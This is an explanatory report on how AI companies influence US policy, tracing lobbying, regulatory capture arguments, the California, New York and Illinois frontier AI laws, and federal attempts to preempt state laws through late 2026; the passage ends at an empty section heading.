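# Industry influence on US AI policy and whether either party will constrain frontier AI developers

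## How US AI rules are made and how companies influence them

AI companies and their investors influence the US rules that apply to them by lobbying Congress and the states, hiring former government employees, funding election campaigns, and talking directly to the president and the people around him. The most important companies here are the frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law setting safety duties for frontier developers as a class.

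People disagree about why the federal government has not done more to constrain frontier AI developers. Some think the industry has won over both parties with money or charm. Others expect one party, these days usually the Democrats, to act once it has the power. Many people in and out of government think light regulation is the right policy, in which case inaction need not be a sign of improper influence. A growing number of activists say neither party will act until it replaces its leaders. Judging between these views requires knowing who can make a rule, where a proposed rule can be blocked, and how companies can influence the process.

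### Who can constrain a developer

Congress can impose a binding constraint, a legal duty that carries a penalty, on every developer in the country. The president can direct federal agencies by executive order, which is faster but much less durable than legislation. Joe Biden signed an order in October 2023 that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

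Agencies write detailed rules under powers that Congress has given them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from anyone, and must consider those comments before it issues the final version. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the agency closest to frontier models, but it works differently, testing advanced models by agreement with the developers.

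States can pass their own AI laws unless Congress overrides them (known as preemption), and they may well act before Congress does. The November 2026 elections left Democrats with 30 governorships and full control of six more state governments than before, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

A federal bill starts in a committee, where the chair decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote, and most bills never get either. If it leaves committee, the speaker of the House or the Senate majority leader decides whether the full chamber votes on it. Most Senate bills then need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, because a minority can otherwise block a vote indefinitely (the filibuster). Both chambers must pass the same text. The president can veto it, and Congress needs two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override the veto. Sponsors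 sometimes avoid some of these steps by attaching their measure to a bill that Congress passes every year, especially the defense authorization act (NDAA), though party leaders still have a large say over what stays in the final text.

This process makes it easier to block a law than to pass one, so the same lobbying budget goes much further in opposition. A company that opposes a federal rule needs the support of one committee chair, or one majority leader, or 41 senators, or the president, while a company that wants a new federal law, such as one that cancels state AI laws, has to win at every stage.

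Republicans run both chambers of Congress until January 3, 2027, when the new Congress begins and Democrats take over the committees and the floor. According to the Los Angeles Times, in *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota U.S. House district following recount* (2026), Democrats will have 260 House seats, their largest majority since 1990, with two Louisiana runoffs due on December 12. Republicans have 173. Democrats won a 56–44 majority in the Senate. Hakeem Jeffries of New York is in line to become speaker. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer, also of New York, as their leader on December 1, defeating a challenge from Chris Van Hollen of Maryland.

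That gives Democrats control of what comes to a vote but less control over what becomes law. They need at least four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. To override a veto with everyone voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican House members. *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (Rio Times, 2026) reports that Trump promised before the election to "veto everything" a Democratic Congress sent him, then said on November 20 that he might work with Democrats on health care. Until his term ends in January 2029, a federal constraint on developers needs either his signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

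Rivalries within Congress can also delay AI rules, which benefits AI companies even when they play no part. Jeffries has declined to rule out a special House panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues relay a report that some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one because it would take subjects away from their own committees.

### A ladder of constraint

Almost everyone in this debate says they support some regulation, but they mean very different things by it. The options can be ranked roughly by how far each would let a government act against a developer's will.

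| Rung | What it means for the developer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | It makes a promise and can drop it | Safety pledges that companies made to the White House in 2023 |
| Transparency law | It must publish its safety policies and report incidents, but the state cannot stop a model | The first frontier AI laws in California and New York |
| Mandatory independent evaluation | People it does not control test its models or audit its practices | Audit clauses in a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, if outsiders do the auditing |
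| Legal liability | It pays damages when its model causes harm | Ordinary negligence suits, or a new AI liability statute |
| Power to halt a model | An official can block a release or order a withdrawal | A proposal from the business group Leadership Now Project |
| Ban | The law forbids making or selling a whole class of product | No federal law does this to frontier models; bills on advanced chips for China come closest |

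The lowest level is not binding. Liability is hard to rank because courts impose it after the harm, and a large enough verdict could hurt a company far more than an audit would.

Which rules a company supports is more informative than whether it "supports regulation". In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), one former congressional staffer says that large companies may want the law to copy what they already do, which would spare them new compliance costs while their competitors have to catch up. For example, a developer that already publishes a safety policy gives up little by endorsing a law that requires one.

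Bills get stronger or weaker as people rewrite them. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was reworking the FRONTIER Act in November 2026. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize, her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte of California, had not agreed to the changes.

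### Four channels of influence

Lobbying is the channel with the best public record. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbying firms, and companies that employ their own lobbyists, to file quarterly reports. These list a dollar total, the subjects and bills the lobbyists worked on, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. The reports omit which officials they met and whether the company supported or opposed a bill. They also don't divide the total by subject, so readers can't tell how much of Google's or Meta's spending went to AI and how much to taxes or privacy. The law also exempts people who spend less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying, which includes most chief executives.

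Companies' hiring of former officials is harder to follow. Registered lobbyists must list the government posts they held in the previous 20 years, but former officials who join a company as policy executives or advisers without registering do not have to. Federal rules make some of them wait before lobbying their old colleagues, but usually let them advise the company behind the scenes from the first day.

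Election spending runs largely through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not give to candidates or coordinate that spending with them. They must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission and itemize what they spend. If a donor is a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret, the filings do not reveal where the money came from, and gifts made in the last weeks of a campaign become public only after the vote. The filings also do not show when a politician drops a bill because a donor might spend against them. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

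Personal access leaves the least public record of the four. No law requires the White House to publish a list of the people who see the president, and dinners, phone calls and friendships mostly go unreported. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described private meetings and salon dinners, and said that refusing to see a lobbyist is generally taken as a snub. One thought that elected officials repeat technology executives' views partly because the officials want to be close to a famous chief executive.

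The public record best covers the activities that are easiest to count, so adding up disclosed dollars overstates the influence of lobbying and election spending and understates that of jobs and friendships.

### What regulatory capture means

The academic idea behind most of these complaints is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry, or one firm in it, instead of the public. Discussions of it usually start with *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Industries want things only the state can provide, such as subsidies, fixed prices, curbs on rival products and, above all, barriers to new competitors. Parties need votes and resources, and industries can supply both through campaign contributions or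 jobs for party workers.

Stigler's best example is truck weight limits. In the early 1930s every state had them, and railroads, which were losing short-haul freight to trucks, had an interest in making them strict. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Across 48 states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads mostly carried long-haul freight that trucks could not yet compete for, and where roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks. Stigler acknowledged that a second test, on which states licensed which occupations first, gave much weaker results.

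Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". A ProMarket retrospective published fifty years after the article lists Stigler's famous line first among its weaknesses because it overclaims.

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) explains why a small industry can beat a large public in a democracy. Each member of a large group gains from a good law whether or not they help to win it, so most do not help. A handful of firms, each with a lot at stake, will organize and pay. The losses from a policy that favors industry are spread across millions of people, who each lose a little and hardly notice. Frontier AI looks like a clear example, with a few very rich companies on one side and everybody else on the other.

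But Olson also thought that an industry was powerful on matters particular to itself and much less so on questions that divide the whole nation, because there it faces other organized groups. His evidence was the National Association of Manufacturers, which spent up to $5.5 million a year on politics and still could not stop measures it opposed. On this view, AI companies should do well on obscure definitions and reporting thresholds, and worse once voters care. Voters do seem to care now. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of those in an NBC exit poll in November 2026 said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

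Wei and colleagues studied what capture looks like in AI policy. They count an outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence produced it. By this definition, companies can capture policy by getting weak rules, no rules, or rules that shut out competitors. In January and February 2024 they held 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each, with congressional staff, academics, and researchers and funders at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four were with people working in Europe. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

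Most interviewees feared weak regulation or no regulation. Only three talked about companies using AI rules against competitors, and one of those thought the worry made little sense when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Interviewees most often raised agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems officials think about and which solutions sound reasonable. It came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and donations in only four, though another expert expected donations to matter later. Most did not think the companies had captured American AI policy yet.

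This records what a small group of well-placed outsiders believed early in 2024, before the first state frontier laws and before AI companies' investors had put large sums into super PACs. It is good evidence of how industry influence works, but weak evidence of how much that influence achieves.

### An argument that cuts both ways

Critics of industry attribute missing rules to corporate capture. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of capture and found 249 cases of them in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The most common were claims such as "regulation stifles innovation", and companies evading or contesting existing laws on matters like copyright and privacy. The count measures how often journalists report such behavior, not whether the behavior changed a law. It also treats the view that regulation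 stifles innovation as a symptom of capture, though many people hold that view without any company's influence.

Opponents of new regulation use the same theory to argue against it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a central AI regulator would depend on the companies for expertise and drift toward their interests. He worries even more that one powerful agency would give lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, who all stand to lose work to AI, a single place to lobby for slowing AI down. He proposes that government license competing private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary and would protect developers from lawsuits over harm their customers do with the models. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites Stigler and Olson to argue that technology giants would shape any new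 AI statute and that judges applying old general law would do better.

Ball's worry about professional lobbies is fair, but his remedy has its own capture problem, because a developer that can choose among certifiers has leverage over them that it lacks over a single agency. Ball recognizes the danger of a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it. The main question is how well they would hold, since certification would free the developer from one of the stronger constraints it faces.

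Companies have found accusations of regulatory capture useful. A LessWrong essay calls it *reverse regulatory capture* when an industry warns of capture to defeat regulation. Wei and colleagues likewise doubt that some corporate accusations of capture are sincere. These accusations can still be correct even if they are self-serving.

### Telling influence from agreement

A rule that matches one group's wishes does not by itself prove capture, as Tran and colleagues note, citing the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. The better test is whether the outcome would have been different without a company's influence, or whether officials already agreed with the company.

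No one can observe what an official would have done without a company's involvement, but it helps to know what the official said before the company approached them, whether they changed position soon after a meeting or donation, and whether colleagues who received neither voted the same way. The most telling cases are those where an official gave up something they had publicly wanted.

Most bills in Congress die whether or not anyone lobbies against them, so the failure of an AI bill is weak evidence of industry power unless someone can identify the committee chair or congressional leader who would otherwise have advanced it.

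A company can influence policy without changing an official's mind if it helps choose the official. Election money can put people in office who already share a donor's views, and hiring people from the industry into government can have the same effect. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees made a similar point about scholars, saying that companies can support people who sincerely hold convenient opinions and have no need to pay anyone to change their views. So even when an official agreed with a company all along, a test for influence has to examine how that person got the job.

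## California and New York: two Democratic governors and the first frontier AI laws

Democrats have controlled the legislature and the governor's office in both California and New York throughout the AI boom, so bills there do not face the divided government and the filibuster that stall them in Washington. Legislators in both states passed strict rules for frontier developers by wide margins. But Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed his state's bill and signed a much milder one a year later, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed hers only after legislators agreed to replace its text.

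### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that it then had to follow.

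The bill also required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or catastrophes on a similar scale from cyberattacks or from a model acting largely on its own. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would need a yearly outside audit of their compliance from 2026, and would have to report any safety incident to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

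Under SB 1047, the attorney general could sue for damages and ask a court to stop a violation. If a violation caused harm or threatened public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for later violations. For the cheapest model covered, those caps were $10 million and $30 million. The bill was almost at the top of the ladder of constraint because it combined mandatory audits, new liability, and a way for the attorney general to halt a model through the courts.

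Wiener had already weakened the bill to get it that far. An earlier version of *SB 1047* would have created a Frontier Model Division with the power to charge fees. The final version instead had a nine-member board, whose main job was to approve updates to the thresholds. In August 2024 Wiener also accepted several changes that Anthropic had requested. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain.

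OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued in a letter to Wiener that the federal government, not individual states, should make such rules. Elon Musk supported the bill. So did the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. CFO Dive also listed Hollywood among the supporters. Democrats were split too, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, publicly opposed the bill. The Senate first passed it 32–1, according to a June 2024 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final vote in August was 30–9.

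Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. He argued that a small, specialized model might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also thought the bill applied stringent standards to a large model's most basic functions, and he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

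Newsom did not adopt OpenAI's argument about federal responsibility. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He also said he had signed over a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

Supporters of the bill thought Newsom's reasons were weak. The blogger thezvi replied line by line, saying that the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That understates the ban on risky releases, which was the bill's strongest provision. But the law Newsom signed in 2025 counts against his main objection. Its duties are weaker, but it uses the same computing threshold and does no more to distinguish a model that works in a hospital from one that writes poems. It also adds a revenue test, so its main duties fall on even fewer companies.

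The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Enough senators had voted for the bill to reach that threshold, but it had passed the Assembly with 48 votes, and an override needed 54.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group to advise on frontier models. One of its three leaders was the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047 and whose start-up had Andreessen Horowitz among its investors. The other two were a Berkeley dean and the head of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on its recommendations.

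In a floor analysis, California legislative staff described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". An earlier draft would have required outside audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement shortly before the final votes. The Senate approved the bill 29–8, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed its predecessor.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they approach catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their risk assessments, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident,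 or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The act also protects employees who work on safety when they report dangers.

The shutdown requirement, the reasonable-care standard, the ban on risky releases, the audits and the board disappeared. Publication and incident-reporting requirements, whistleblower protection and a plan for a public computing cluster remained in some form. The maximum penalty is now $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that can owe it.

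The law requires somewhat more than disclosure. A developer breaks it by releasing a dangerous model that its framework promised to hold back. But the developer writes that promise itself and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers have some duties too, such as reporting incidents, but the $1 million penalty applies only to large ones. Most of the law therefore does not bind a heavily funded laboratory whose revenue is too low for it to count as large.

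Anthropic endorsed SB 53 about three weeks before Newsom signed it. In March 2025, OpenAI had asked the White House to override state AI laws in favor of a voluntary federal arrangement (Fortune, 2025). In August it asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California's rules by following federal or European ones. The signed law contains a narrower version of that idea, letting the state accept equivalent federal rules for incident reporting. By 2026 OpenAI was encouraging other states to pass laws like California's.

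### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own bill in June 2025, while California's was still considering SB 53. The New York bill's sponsors were Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), usually called the RAISE Act, was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, whatever their revenue. It also covered cheaper models trained on a frontier model's output, a technique known as distillation.

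The bill barred developers from releasing a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". They had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including thefts and control failures that showed an increased risk, even if nobody had been hurt. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general could seek an injunction. Unlike SB 1047, the bill did not require audits.

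Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that labor groups, start-ups, some investors and Hinton supported the bill, as did 84% of New Yorkers in a poll. Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and the trade group Tech:NYC opposed it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies, though Anthropic took no formal position that summer.

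New York governors can bargain over a bill after the legislature passes it. The governor signs the original on the understanding that legislators will soon pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that changes it. Hochul does this with roughly one in seven of the bills that reach her, according to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation.

In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul sent back the RAISE Act with its whole text crossed out. Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* that the replacement matched California's law, SB 53, almost word for word. The big developers already had to obey that law, so a copy would have added little beyond letting a second attorney general punish them. One person who had seen the draft told Lapowsky there was little difference between signing it and vetoing the bill.

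After about ten days of negotiation with the sponsors, Hochul signed the bill on December 19. According to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), the sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline, a requirement that companies describe their safety measures in detail, and a new state office to oversee developers. They did not win back the ban on risky releases or the test based on computing cost. Bores argued that the deal at least proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

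The promised second bill replaced the text that the legislature had passed in June with the negotiated version. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, large developers must file a statement of ownership with the new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay the office's costs. The office can also write rules and add reporting requirements without going back to the legislature. This authority may prove to be New York's most useful addition, though the office also gives companies another official to lobby.

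The final law restored the 72-hour deadline, but this was a smaller win than it looked because the law kept California's narrower definition of an incident. If someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), the developer has to report the theft only if it results in death or injury. The legislature's version would also have required a report if the theft clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe.

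| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100m in compute | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with over $500m in revenue | Developers that spent over $100m on compute, including for some distilled models | Same as SB 53 |
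| Main duties | Shutdown capability, safety protocol, reasonable care, yearly audits | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and implement a safety protocol, keep test records, use appropriate safeguards | SB 53's duties in more detail, plus registration and fees |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, on SB 53's narrower definition |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | $1m per violation | $10m, then $30m | $1m, then $3m |
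| Power over release | Ban on unreasonably risky releases | None | Ban on unreasonably risky releases | None |
| Place on the ladder | Audits, liability and power to halt a model through a court | Transparency law | Power to halt a model through a court | Transparency law |

The California and New York legislatures sought a power to halt dangerous models, but each state ended up with a transparency law. According to the findings in both laws, the major developers had already voluntarily adopted safety frameworks as "an industry best practice", so the main change for those companies is that they can no longer quietly drop the practice.

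### Reverse federalism

By 2026 OpenAI had a strategy of encouraging big states to pass matching laws of this kind until they amounted to the national standard that Congress had not passed. Chris Lehane, a former Democratic strategist who runs the company's global affairs, calls this "reverse federalism". He told Bordelon (2026), in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, that he had modeled the plan on the technology industry's work on data privacy, where lobbyists won near-identical laws in many states while Congress passed nothing. Privacy advocates disliked those laws, especially because they did not let people sue over violations.

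Lehane told Bordelon that OpenAI had changed its approach because states such as California were going to regulate anyway, and the only question was what kind of rules they would choose.

Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, calls for common state requirements that developers publish a safety framework and the results of their risk assessments, report serious incidents, and submit to independent audits. He accepts that bills pick up other provisions on the way to passage, but warns against "policy creep". He argues that states should not conduct highly technical reviews or handle major national security risks, because federal experts are better equipped, with more staff and access to classified systems. He wants CAISI to lead the testing of the most advanced models.

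That last argument is reasonable, because a state office would struggle to hire people who can judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. It is also convenient for OpenAI, since CAISI has tested models by agreement, and an agreement is easier for a company to accept than an order. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* objected to OpenAI's proposal in September 2026 because well-resourced labs already do everything on its list, while a smaller company would have to build a compliance department. But the state laws would exempt companies with less revenue from their main duties, so the objection applies mostly to a federal law without a revenue threshold.

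Reverse federalism also means that a company that softens one state's law can benefit in other states. Bordelon reported that OpenAI's lobbyists had substantial input into both the California and New York laws. Once California had settled on a mild text, any governor who wanted a moderate option could copy it, and New York's governor did.

### Illinois and the position in late 2026

Illinois's law went further than California's and New York's. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the two companies were backing opposing bills in the state on who should be held responsible for an AI catastrophe. By mid-May OpenAI had endorsed a different bill, SB 315, which added a yearly independent third-party audit to the California and New York model. Anthropic supported it too. Governor JB Pritzker, also a Democrat, signed it on July 6.

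Not all of the industry agreed. In WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), a representative of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Nathan Calvin of the AI safety group Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed in 2025 over his work on SB 53, told Politico he was pleasantly surprised by the company's support.

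The Illinois audits are limited. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework. A company with a weak framework can therefore pass by following it. Even so, Illinois reaches the third rung of the ladder, mandatory independent evaluation, two years after Newsom rejected a bill that included audits.

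As of early December 2026, California's law has been in force for eleven months. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. According to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*, the alleged violation could expose the company to millions of dollars in fines. Only the attorney general can sue over the accusation. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers quoted by Dougherty (2026) estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. All three laws are still vulnerable to federal attempts to cancel them, including an executive order that Trump signed a week before Hochul approved the RAISE Act.

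### Pressure or judgement

Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, reported that Conway and Tech:NYC had held fundraisers for Hochul in the weeks before her rewrite, and that Tech:NYC had publicly asked for a bill closer to California's. A group that Andreessen Horowitz backs had spent more than $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation in New York. The week of the rewrite, a super PAC whose funders include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president launched an ad against Bores, who was running for Congress. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that this had scared Hochul.

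But the other side also raised money for Hochul. Bores held a fundraiser that brought her $250,000, and she still crossed out his bill. Her office told Lapowsky that donations have no effect on her decisions. Dayen's sources suspected that she had left the bill on her desk for months to raise money from both camps. If so, she was willing to take the money, but we still don't know which donors, if any, changed her mind. Both reporters relied on fundraisers, spending and accounts of the draft from people who had seen it. Records of who met the governor and what they asked her for would be much better evidence, but neither reporter had them.

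Hochul could have trimmed the RAISE Act's fines or raised its thresholds, as she does with many bills. Instead, she replaced the whole text with California's, which Tech:NYC wanted the bill to resemble. That looks like industry influence, but Lapowsky also reported that the rewrite went further than Tech:NYC had sought, and that the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording. A governor simply following the group's wishes would have kept that wording. Copying California's text wholesale fits better with Hochul's own explanation, reported in eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, that she wanted a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind.

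There is a decent case for that policy. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* argues that companies could face 50 sets of safety standards, and that SB 1047 would have made developers liable under testing standards that were still vague. In 2024 nobody could say with much confidence what counted as an "unreasonable risk" from a language model, and a court would have had to decide. But uniformity doesn't explain why the release ban had to be removed from New York's bill. A developer can obey both California's law and a stricter New York rule, since California's law doesn't require it to release a dangerous model.

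Newsom's case is harder to judge. The timing suited the industry, and the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) thanked him on behalf of business, but a simpler explanation appears near the top of his veto message, where he wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He may have wanted to protect the jobs and tax revenue those companies bring, which would not require lobbying or the exchange of favors that Stigler described.

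Industry influence probably did more to shape the content of the laws than to determine whether the states acted. Newsom promised new rules when he vetoed SB 1047, and he kept the promise. California and New York both dropped the powers to halt a model after companies and investors had fought hard against the bills that contained them. Anthropic backed the California law before Newsom signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI backed the Illinois bill before it reached Pritzker. Pritzker signed audit requirements into law over the objections of TechNet, a trade group, so industry opposition does not always prevail. But none of the three governors has yet signed a frontier safety law that the leading developers all opposed.

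## Lobbying Congress to override state AI laws

Much of the technology industry wanted Washington to override state AI laws, and OpenAI asked the White House for a version of this in March 2025. Over the next 21 months, supporters tried to achieve this through a budget bill, a defense bill, an executive order, a White House plan and a bipartisan House bill. As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed any form of preemption, and the House bill now looks very different from what the industry first asked for.

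### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws to the budget bill that carried Trump's tax cuts. The bill offered no federal safety rules in their place. The Senate can pass this kind of bill with a simple majority, so Democrats could not filibuster it, but every provision has to be mainly about federal money. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the moratorium into a condition on broadband funding. A state that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund would have had to suspend its AI laws.

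Few people noticed the moratorium clause at first. The House passed the bill 215–214, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, later said she had not known about the clause and would have voted no if she had.

That June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the clause. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the New York Times that a ten-year ban was too blunt and that Congress should require transparency from developers instead.

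Senate Democrats had 47 votes, so they needed four Republicans to strike the clause. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was a likely defector, because her state had passed a law in 2024 protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. On Sunday, June 29, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted rules on child safety and on the use of artists' likenesses. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* relays a report that she accepted partly because she thought Cruz would then be more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act.

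The deal lasted about a day. The new text protected those state laws only if they did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and a company could claim that almost any rule did. LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis on Sunday night arguing that the exemptions might not do what Blackburn wanted, and advocacy groups took it to Senate leaders on Monday. Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, activists close to Trump's movement, reportedly called Blackburn's office. Late on Monday she abandoned the compromise and signed on to an amendment to remove the moratorium. Cruz gave up and endorsed it too, and it passed 99–1 early on July 1. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it.

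The margin overstates the opposition. Cruz voted to delete his own proposal, and other supporters had no reason to defend a clause that was about to lose. The outcome depended on a handful of Republicans, and one of them, Blackburn, had been ready to accept a five-year freeze that would have covered frontier safety laws. Transformer guessed that a moratorium confined to laws like SB 1047, California's vetoed safety bill, would have passed, and her behavior supports that guess. The companies lost because their clause also threatened laws protecting children and musicians, which had more powerful supporters in the Senate than AI safety did.

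### The defense bill and the executive order

Cruz and Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, both said they would look for another way to pass preemption. In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding it to the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, and Trump publicly urged Congress to pass it in that bill or separately. The defense bill was attractive because Congress always passes it. But it needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats could block it, which they could not do with the budget. Some Republican governors objected again. On December 2 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that the defense bill was not the best place for preemption, and the final text left it out. No member had to vote on the proposal, so it is not known how close it came to passing.

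Trump signed Executive Order 14365 nine days later. A president cannot cancel a state law, so the order works indirectly. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the federal broadband program money left over once they have paid for building networks.

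The main test was Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which required companies to guard against discrimination when they used AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged it in court. Legislators rewrote the law before any judge ruled, and on May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably sped up the change, but Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it, and the state had already postponed it once.

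The administration also opposed a pending frontier AI transparency bill in Utah. In February 2026, a White House office wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote, but it then died in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later unseated a state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

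In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement arguing that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to override state law. As of late November 2026, neither the FTC's theory nor the task force had led to a court ruling on the question.

Federal pressure probably helped weaken one law and stop one bill, which is more than the industry had won in Congress. It did not deter every state. In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill, but Lamont, a Democrat, signed it.

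### Offering something in return

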